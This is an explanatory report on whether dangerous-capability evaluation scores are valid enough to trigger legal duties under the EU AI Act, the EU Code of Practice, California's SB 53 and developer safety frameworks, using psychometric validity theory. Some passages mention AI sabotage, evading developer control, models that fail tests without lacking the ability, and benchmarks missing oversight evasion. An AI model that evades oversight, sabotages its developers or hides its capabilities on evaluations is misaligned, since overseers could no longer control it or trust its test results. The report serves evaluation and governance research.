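# Whether dangerous-capability evaluation scores are valid enough to trigger legal duties

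## Capability scores and what makes a score valid

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, run these tests during development and before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of such developers, lists six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) whose published frameworks name capabilities too dangerous to release without safeguards. The developers use test results to decide whether a model has these capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a statute on frontier models, now also attach legal or quasi-legal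 consequences to the results.

Basing legal duties on a score makes sense only if the score means what people take it to mean. Psychologists and educational researchers call this validity, and they have argued over it for about a century because schools, clinics and employers also use test scores to make decisions about people.

### The kinds of evaluation

Most capability evaluations are one of four kinds. As a harmless example of how they differ, suppose someone needed to know whether a model could teach a beginner to bake sourdough bread.

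A question set, also called a benchmark, is a fixed list of questions with known answers. A set on bread-making might have twenty multiple-choice questions about yeast, flour and oven temperature, which a program marks. Developers who test for biological capabilities commonly use LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests knowledge that might interest a malicious actor. These sets are quick to run, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that they often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do.

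In a task-based test, the model must produce a working result, usually over many steps and with software tools. A baking test might give the model the temperature logs and control program of a bakery's proofing cabinet and require a schedule that makes a simulated dough rise. In a cyber test, the model must break into a practice network.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model for hours or days to find out how much it can help. A master baker, for example, would describe a series of failed loaves and rate whether the model's advice could have rescued them. The score is a human judgement, perhaps on a scale with written criteria.

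A human uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. Suppose 60 people who have never baked each try to make a loaf, and 30 of them, chosen at random, may use the model. If 18 people succeed with the model and 9 succeed without it, the uplift is 30 percentage points. With groups that small, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 54 points.

Red-teaming and uplift studies take more time and expert labour, but in the Forum's view they give better evidence about risk outside the test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU Code requires developers to evaluate each risk they have identified, with benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples. Developers often start with the less demanding tests. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already judged safe, the Forum says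 testing can stop there. A finding that a model is safe can therefore rest on question sets alone. If the new model does not score consistently lower, the developer may test for "bottlenecks", the skills that experts think an attacker could not succeed without, and then may simulate a long stretch of the attack.

### From answers to a score

The simplest score is the proportion of questions answered correctly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that gets 15 of 20 mathematical olympiad questions right and so scores 75%. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers often give it several attempts at each question and must choose how to combine the results.

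A score can average over all attempts, or it can use pass@k, which counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving an item within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 20% chance of solving each item on each attempt therefore has an expected average score of 20% and an expected pass@5 score of 67%. A model that always solves 4 of 20 items and never solves the other 16 scores 20% on both measures.

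The right figure depends on the user. The higher figure suits a user who can recognise a good answer among five, as an intruder can when one of five attempts opens the system. A beginner following laboratory instructions may be unable to tell which of five versions is right. Developers nonetheless report pass@5 results in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

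### The chain from score to legal category

An official who treats a high score as grounds for a legal duty infers that the model has an ability, that the ability makes some serious harm more likely, and that the harm is the kind the law describes. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind.

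The observed score can itself be wrong. A marking program set to accept "450 °F" may reject "232 °C", and the total then understates how many questions the model answered correctly, even if every later step in the chain is sound.

A correctly calculated score can still misrepresent a model's ability. The score may be too low because the testers used a clumsy prompt or withheld a tool that any real user would have. If the questions leaked into the model's training data, the score may be too high because the model recalls answers it could not have worked out.

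A model's ability is a poor guide to its hazard when the skill it has is not the one attackers lack. If novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, a model with excellent textbook knowledge may add little danger. Experts can also pick the wrong bottleneck, and then a model that lacks the tested skill may still help an attacker by a route that nobody examined. The Forum presents simulation of the whole scenario as a way to avoid assuming that experts have picked the right bottleneck, though the simulation still needs a realistic design and enough participants to detect an effect.

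Finally, a real hazard can fall outside the legal category. A model that let thieves empty many bank accounts one at a time could cause more than $1 billion of damage in total without any single incident coming near that figure.

Doubts about each link also compound. If each of the four links has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66%.

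### What validity means

Two kinds of evidence for a test are older than the modern theory of validity. Content evidence shows that the items cover what the test is meant to measure in the right proportions. For example, the questions in a bread-making test should not all be about ovens. Criterion evidence shows that scores correlate with an independent outcome, such as whether people who follow the model's advice produce edible loaves.

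In the early 1950s, neither checking a test's content nor comparing its scores with an outcome seemed enough to validate some psychological tests. Nobody could list every behaviour that makes up anxiety, for example, and no single outcome settles whether a person is anxious. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how such tests could be valid. A construct is an attribute that a test should reflect but that nobody can observe directly, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of it.

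"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. If X is used only to predict sweating, this result needs no interpretation. If someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition, and further studies can help decide between them. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

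The ability to help a novice build a weapon is a construct in this sense. No one can let novices try to build one and count the successes, and no agreed list of the relevant tasks exists. The evidence has to come from a pattern of results, including results that rule out other explanations for a high score, an obvious one being general knowledge. The Forum advises developers who compare a new model with an old one to choose tests that correlate strongly with broad capabilities, so that they need not test every dangerous field exhaustively. This sensibly saves effort, but a test whose scores rise with those on every other test gives little reason to think that it measures the dangerous skill in particular.

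When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. They put the burden of proof on the test when someone wants to use it in practice. Until there is enough evidence that the test is valid, they would use its results to suggest conclusions for other evidence to confirm, but not to settle a decision.

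In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treated content, criterion and construct validity as evidence for one judgement about what scores mean and what actions they justify. He named two ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow to cover the construct it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct raises or lowers scores. A mathematics examination written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are too low, while a reading test gives pupils who already know the passage scores that are too high. The direction of the error matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because irrelevant difficulty can make a dangerous model look safe and irrelevant easiness can make a harmless one look dangerous.

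Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity. Bad consequences count against validity only when they occur because the test is too narrow or its scores contain irrelevant variance. Bad consequences of an accurate result are a matter for social policy. If a model really is dangerous, the resulting expense to its developer is therefore no argument against the test.

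Michael Kane gave the theory a more practical form. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, he holds that validation applies to a proposed interpretation or use of scores, not to the test or the scores themselves. The person who proposes it must write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to the decision, and others can then challenge each one. More ambitious claims need more support. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of olympiad mathematics, where success is fair evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

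Kane adds that evidence supporting an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use based on that interpretation. Evidence might show convincingly that a score reflects knowledge of laboratory protocols, but excusing a developer from safeguards because of a low score would need separate evidence, including evidence about what happens when the inference is wrong. Conversely, a court could reject that use without rejecting the interpretation.

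Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has merged two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. Shepard (2016) defends the merger, as does *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidance of three American professional bodies, AERA, APA and NCME. She treats interpretation and use as one idea because people design tests for particular purposes and should judge them by those purposes. Cizek's separation has some appeal in law, where scientists may be competent to say what a score means and legislatures to say what should follow. But triggering a legal duty is a use of a score, and both views require that use to be defended. Whether a score is valid for that use will not have a plain yes-or-no answer, because validity is a matter of degree, as Messick (1990)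 says in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*.

### Why a reliable test can be invalid

Reliability is how little a score changes when testers repeat the measurement or change its incidental details. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. Despite its name, the true score is only the average over many repetitions, so it includes any bias that recurs every time.

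Suppose that 40% of the variation in a group of models' scores comes from the dangerous ability, 50% from how readily each model refuses alarming questions, and 10% from chance. The reliability is 0.90, which looks excellent, but less than half of the variation comes from the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that refuses the same questions in every run gets the same low score each time, so repeating the test doesn't show what the model knows.

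Agreement among a test's items does not guarantee validity either. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency may lower validity. Answers to twenty questions on oven temperature will be more consistent with one another than answers to twenty questions on all of baking, but the oven questions will cover less of the subject.

Under the classical model, the correlation between a test and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.49 cannot correlate above 0.70 with anything. It is much harder to estimate how much of a test's reliable variance reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetical knowledge, which is irrelevant to creativity as they define it, and 0.60 with a laboratory task that is somewhat relevant. Squaring the correlations attributes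 at least 16% of the reliable variance to something irrelevant and, tentatively, at least 36% to creativity, which puts creativity's share between 36% and 84%.

### Passes, false passes and false alarms

Using a score as a trigger requires choosing a cut-off score, at which the model is treated as having reached the capability level where a duty begins. The word "pass" then becomes ambiguous. In coding tests, and in the metric pass@5, it means that the model solved the problem. When a company announces that its model passed its safety tests, it usually means that the model scored low. Here, a pass is always a score below the cut-off, taken as showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A false pass is a pass by a model that has the capability.

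| | Score below the cut-off | Score at or above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | False pass | Correct detection |
| Model lacks the capability | Correct pass | False alarm |

A model that completes a task under fair conditions has shown that it can, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misread the format, lacked a tool or run out of attempts. The tester has to rule out these other explanations before treating the failure as evidence of inability.

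A false alarm first affects the developer, which may add safeguards it did not need, tighten security or delay a release. It also affects customers, for instance when a safeguard blocks a biology student's ordinary questions. A false pass mainly harms people outside the company, who had no part in the decision and may never learn that a model was involved. The developer may also suffer later, if a court or regulator traces the harm back to it. In the short run, though, the company that chooses, runs and interprets the test has more to lose from a false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who assess a model from the staff who develop it, but both groups still work for the company that a delay would hurt.

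## What the laws and company frameworks make a score decide

Most of the texts that give capability scores legal weight treat a score as one piece of evidence. They work like a rule against driving too fast for the conditions, under which a court weighs a radar reading along with the rain and the traffic. Under a 50 km/h speed limit, by contrast, the reading is decisive because the law sets the number and penalizes drivers for exceeding it. A score's effect under any of these texts depends on which finding triggers a duty, who makes that finding, who chooses the cut-off score and who may change it.

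### Classification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, show that it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A benchmark score therefore has to be compared with the leading models' scores, and a score of 70% could count as high-impact one year and ordinary the next. The capabilities need not be dangerous. A model could match the leaders in translation and mathematics, so a broad benchmark would suit Article 51 better than a set of questions about weapons.

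Benchmarks are seldom needed to show high-impact capabilities, because Article 51 also presumes them in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and low scores would support that argument. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, and the numbers of business users and registered end-users.

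The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubt that training compute will remain a good stand-in for capability. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Among other remedies, they want the Commission to explore thresholds that take capabilities into account. The Commission can change the compute figure and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. If it added benchmarks, a score could come much closer to deciding a model's legal status.

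Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to run evaluations, including adversarial testing, that follow standardised protocols and reflect the state of the art, to identify and mitigate the risks. These tests have to measure hazard, whereas Article 51 concerns how advanced the model is, and evidence that a benchmark works for one purpose does not show that it works for the other. Article 55 prescribes no particular test or cut-off score.

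### Risk tiers in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides more detail. Its safety and security chapter gives providers one way to show that they meet Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary, and adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to define systemic risk tiers for the risks it has identified. It must base the tiers on model capabilities, but may add other metrics, such as a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, a signatory may use other criteria, except for the four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

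The glossary does not define "measurable". Suppose a company sets a tier at the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. That ability is a construct, so the company has to choose a test to represent it and a cut-off score on that test. Measure 4.1 leaves both choices to the company, and it does not rule out a tier that experts judge against written criteria instead of a numerical score.

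The Code requires measurable tiers, which describe what a model can do. Signatories must separately judge how much risk is acceptable at each tier, and describe and justify that judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code, paraphrases Measure 4.1 imprecisely as requiring measurable thresholds for acceptable risk.

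That judgement must include an "appropriate" safety margin to allow for gaps in the evidence, but the Code gives no figure for the margin. The Code's examples of gaps are capability gains after the test, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, a poor record of similar assessments, and users getting around the safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon may not be, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. A model that reaches a tier can still go on sale if the signatory judges that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, so a high score leads to safeguards, while a halt depends on the finding about overall risk. If an evaluation wrongly places a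 model below a tier, the signatory may never consider whether safeguards are adequate, because its framework does not yet require them.

The signatory explains its reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the finding that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant evaluation results, how the company scored them, comparisons with human baselines where applicable, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to verify a score, but they can show that the grading program rejected correct answers or that the model refused to answer. The AI Office can ask for more.

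A signatory to the Code can revise its own tiers without waiting for the AI Office's consent. It must record what changed and why, keep its framework at least state of the art, and give the Office the unredacted update within five business days of approving it.

### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

In one part of the Code, scores nearly determine a legal consequence. Appendix 2.2 lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk only if the new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks are all at or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk.

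Suppose the reference model scored 62% on a biology benchmark. If the new model scores 61% there and no higher than the reference model on the other benchmarks, it meets the benchmark condition. If it scores 70%, the signatory must explain why the increase is minor or give up the exemption. If the model qualifies for a risk, the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the Model Report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models.

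Two other conditions limit this reliance on benchmarks. The signatory must not reasonably foresee any materially different way the harm could occur, and must know of no difference between the models, such as in architecture or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk. Both conditions depend on what the signatory knows. If the benchmarks miss a dangerous skill, the scores can stay the same while the skill improves, and the signatory may have no other reason to look for it.

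The reference model may have little evidence behind it. A signatory can use a model that has been through the full assessment and whose Model Report has reached the AI Office, or one that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In either case, the signatory must understand the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as the standard of safety without having gone through the Code's assessment, and a false pass on that model would carry over to each later model that relied on it.

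### Whether the Code requires construct validity

Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations to have high scientific and technical rigour, which the Code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines each.

Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. A signatory might show it by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, controlling for confounding variables, or re-running the test under different conditions. Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions, so that others can check them. Reliability, in psychologists' sense, overlaps with both.

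An evaluation has external validity if it is suitably calibrated for its results to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". As evidence, the Code suggests documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is.

The chapter does not use the term "construct validity", and its definition of external validity covers only part of that concept. If a model correctly answers 80% of a set of baking questions and 79% of the questions real bakers send it, the test result is an excellent proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. But it does not show that the model can help a beginner bake an edible loaf, because beginners may fail for reasons that no written answer fixes. Similarly, a test of biological knowledge could meet the definition without showing much about whether a model helps a novice build a weapon.

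A regulator could reply that "model behaviour" should include all the assistance a model gives a novice, and that a proxy for that assistance must represent it fairly. The Code's rule on interpretation supports this reading because it requires signatories to read every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the Code's suggested evidence for external validity concerns only the test environment, not whether the tasks cover the dangerous ability in the right proportions or whether scores merely track general knowledge. The reference to confounding variables under internal validity partly addresses the problem of general knowledge. The Code gives less attention to Messick's other worry, that a test may be too narrow for its construct.

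Measure 3.2 offers a firmer basis for demanding construct validity. It requires evaluation methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of assessing or mitigating that risk. A test that doesn't measure the hazard isn't suitable for assessing it, even if its scores are reproducible. This is close to Kane's principle that validation applies to a proposed use of scores, and it would let the AI Office question a test's construct validity without stretching the meaning of "external".

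### SB 53 and the developer's own promise

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU presumption. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of incident. A model might give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.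 A model could score high on textbook questions largely by giving information that the definition excludes, so a question set would need to show that the model adds something beyond what public sources offer.

In California, scores get their legal effect from *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. The section sets no numeric cut-off and lists no tests. Before or when it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third parties took part.

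The words "comply with" turn a private policy into a legal duty, whose content depends on how the developer wrote the policy. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that breaks into more than half of a set of practice networks. If a model breaks into 54% of them, the developer breaks the law by releasing it without the safeguards. If the framework instead promises to weigh all the evidence about cyber capability, the same score triggers no duty by itself. The more exact promise is easier to enforce, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the vaguer one. Developers also have a scientific reason to avoid exact promises, since a fixed cut-off on a poor test would bind them to a meaningless number.

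A developer can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the section doesn't require prior approval. On its face, this means a developer whose model scored 54% could raise the cut-off to 60%, publish its reasons and continue. However, the section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

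### The companies' frameworks

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. It treats capability thresholds as a common element of these policies. These are levels at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

The best-known frameworks may not be the ones with legal force. Anthropic announced that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 for both SB 53 and the EU Code, but its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. A lawyer asking whether a score triggered a duty in California should therefore start with the compliance document. The voluntary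 one may still matter, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers a developer's public statements about managing catastrophic risk, not only those in the compliance document.

**Anthropic.** Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage.
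- A model could substitute for the scarce expertise that limits the development of novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Anthropic or others rely so heavily on AI systems, with such extensive access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI could plausibly have doubled the pace of AI progress.

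This policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but the compliance framework covers them. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and outputs. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more uses. The third threshold mainly calls for Anthropic to explain the risk in periodic Risk Reports. The fourth adds ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of AI development and outside review.

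None of these thresholds has a cut-off score. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

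Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied consequences more closely to capability. The 2023 version defined capability levels and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI. In 2024 Anthropic replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels.

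Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the current version, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but it reserves the right to pause in others. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day as version 3.0 by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, though readers may have taken the earlier commitments as binding.

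Later revisions in 2026 changed what some thresholds mean. Version 3.1 clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 specified that the research threshold is not met if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools, because Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue without accelerating. The change may be sensible, but the same evidence about a model's contribution to research could have met the threshold under one reading and not under another.

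Whether to rely on judgement or fixed tests is disputed. Anthropic's case for judgement is consistent with validity theory, which holds that conclusions should rest on a body of evidence rather than any single score. But outsiders cannot easily check the judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so as not to rely on those assessments alone.

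**OpenAI.** Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The framework distinguishes these capability thresholds from "indicative thresholds", which are cut-off scores on automated tests. A model that reaches an indicative threshold may have reached a capability level, so the framework calls for closer examination. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group.

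For example, OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, a model it was preparing to release in mid-2026. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on evaluation results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. After more tests, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that the model met the threshold, because with suitable tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Between those dates, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, which it was then applying to its most capable model.

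Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research. "Early warning" evaluations have lower alert thresholds, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. An alert leads to analysis and a response plan. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before general release. The lower alert threshold leaves room for error, but its usefulness depends on how well the early-warning score tracks the capability.

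| Text | Who sets the threshold | Who runs the test | What the score triggers | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | EU legislators set 10^25 FLOP; no benchmark cut-off | Provider or Commission | Evidence for or against classification as a systemic-risk model | Commission, by delegated act |
| EU Code, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | Signatory | Signatory, with external evaluators unless exempt | Safeguards planned for the tier; a halt if the signatory finds the risk unacceptable | Signatory, with notice to the AI Office |
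| EU Code, Appendix 2.2 | The reference model's scores serve as the cut-off | Signatory | Equal or lower scores, with other conditions, remove the need for external evaluation | Signatory, by choosing another eligible reference model |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Developer, possibly with third parties | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | Developer, with published reasons within 30 days |
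| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with external parties as appropriate | Evidence for a judgement about the threshold, and then planned safeguards | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI | OpenAI, sometimes with external parties | Closer examination; safeguards if OpenAI finds High or Critical capability | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, sometimes with external parties | Analysis and a response plan; a safety case at a critical level | Google DeepMind |

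## Defining the hazard and choosing tests to represent it

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code names the tests a developer must use, so each developer has to turn a legal phrase into questions and tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues describe this work using a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The evaluator starts with a background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a phrase, then writes an explicit definition, and only then chooses measurable indicators. If the evaluator skips the definition, the benchmark ends up defining the ability, and nobody can tell what the benchmark has left out.

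### From "expert-level assistance" to a test specification

SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon is ambiguous. It could mean help as good as a human expert would give, which an evaluator can test by comparing the model's answers with experts' answers. It could also mean help that lets someone perform like an expert, which an evaluator can test only by watching people use the model.

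The phrase also doesn't specify who receives the help. A working microbiologist would need very different help from a model than someone with no scientific training. Anthropic's first weapons threshold specifies people with basic technical backgrounds, but another developer could choose differently. Making a weapon also has several stages, broadly planning, obtaining materials, production and release. A model might help a great deal with one stage and hardly at all with the next.

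The evaluator also needs a comparison, because SB 53 excludes information that is already public. The evaluator could give the same questions to people who have a search engine but no AI model. If they answer 70% correctly and the model answers 75%, the model has added little on that test. Lawyers could still dispute the result, because all the facts may be public even though no public source selects the relevant ones and fits them to one person's problem, as an adviser does.

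| Part of the construct | What a question set can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Whether the model can answer questions pitched at that person's level | Whether the person understands the advice and can act on it |
| Which stages | Knowledge relevant to each stage, if the questions cover them all | Hands-on skill, and getting from one stage to the next |
| How good the help is | Whether answers match those of experts | Whether the model notices a user's mistakes and adapts over weeks |
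| What other sources offer | Whether people with a search engine find the same answers | Whether the model saves enough time or effort to matter |

Test designers in education record such decisions in a specification, which sets how many items each part of the construct gets. The proportions matter because a total score can hide how a model did on the most important part. Suppose a test has 60 questions on background knowledge and 20 on solving practical problems. Model A answers 54 of the knowledge questions and 4 of the practical ones correctly, while model B answers 42 and 16. Both score 58 out of 80. If novices mostly fail on practical problems, B is the more dangerous model, but only separate scores for the two parts would show this.

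### Proxy tasks

Evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators identify ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do the tasks. They take some action, such as withholding release, if the model succeeds, and assume it probably lacks the dangerous ability if it fails.

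That last inference holds only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A quiz on elementary biology might nearly meet this condition, because a model without that knowledge could hardly advise anyone on making a biological weapon. Failing the quiz would be reassuring, but passing it would be weak evidence of danger, since many harmless models can pass. By contrast, success at a long simulation of a whole project would be alarming, but a model that failed might still help a real attacker who took a different route or needed help with only one stage.

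Once models can answer the easy questions, evaluators have to use harder proxies to rule out danger, and it is harder to argue that a model must pass these to be dangerous. A model may fail a set of multiple-choice questions on practical problems and still help a novice who describes what went wrong and asks follow-up questions. To rule this out, evaluators need to know why the model got the questions wrong and whether it would avoid the same errors in a conversation.

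A proxy can also be too easy in ways its designer did not intend. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). In the preprint, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. Any developer of a task-based test could easily run a do-nothing agent as a check.

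### What existing benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how far widely used benchmarks cover the abilities that the EU Code tells developers to consider. They took thirteen capabilities from the Code, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as hallucination (presenting false information as fact). They chose five benchmarks reported in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a collection of examination questions in 57 subjects. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with every capability and propensity it seemed to test.

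The labeller found no questions on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automated AI research. These three capabilities are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. It found 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 31 on offensive cyber skills and 5 on autonomy. On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination.

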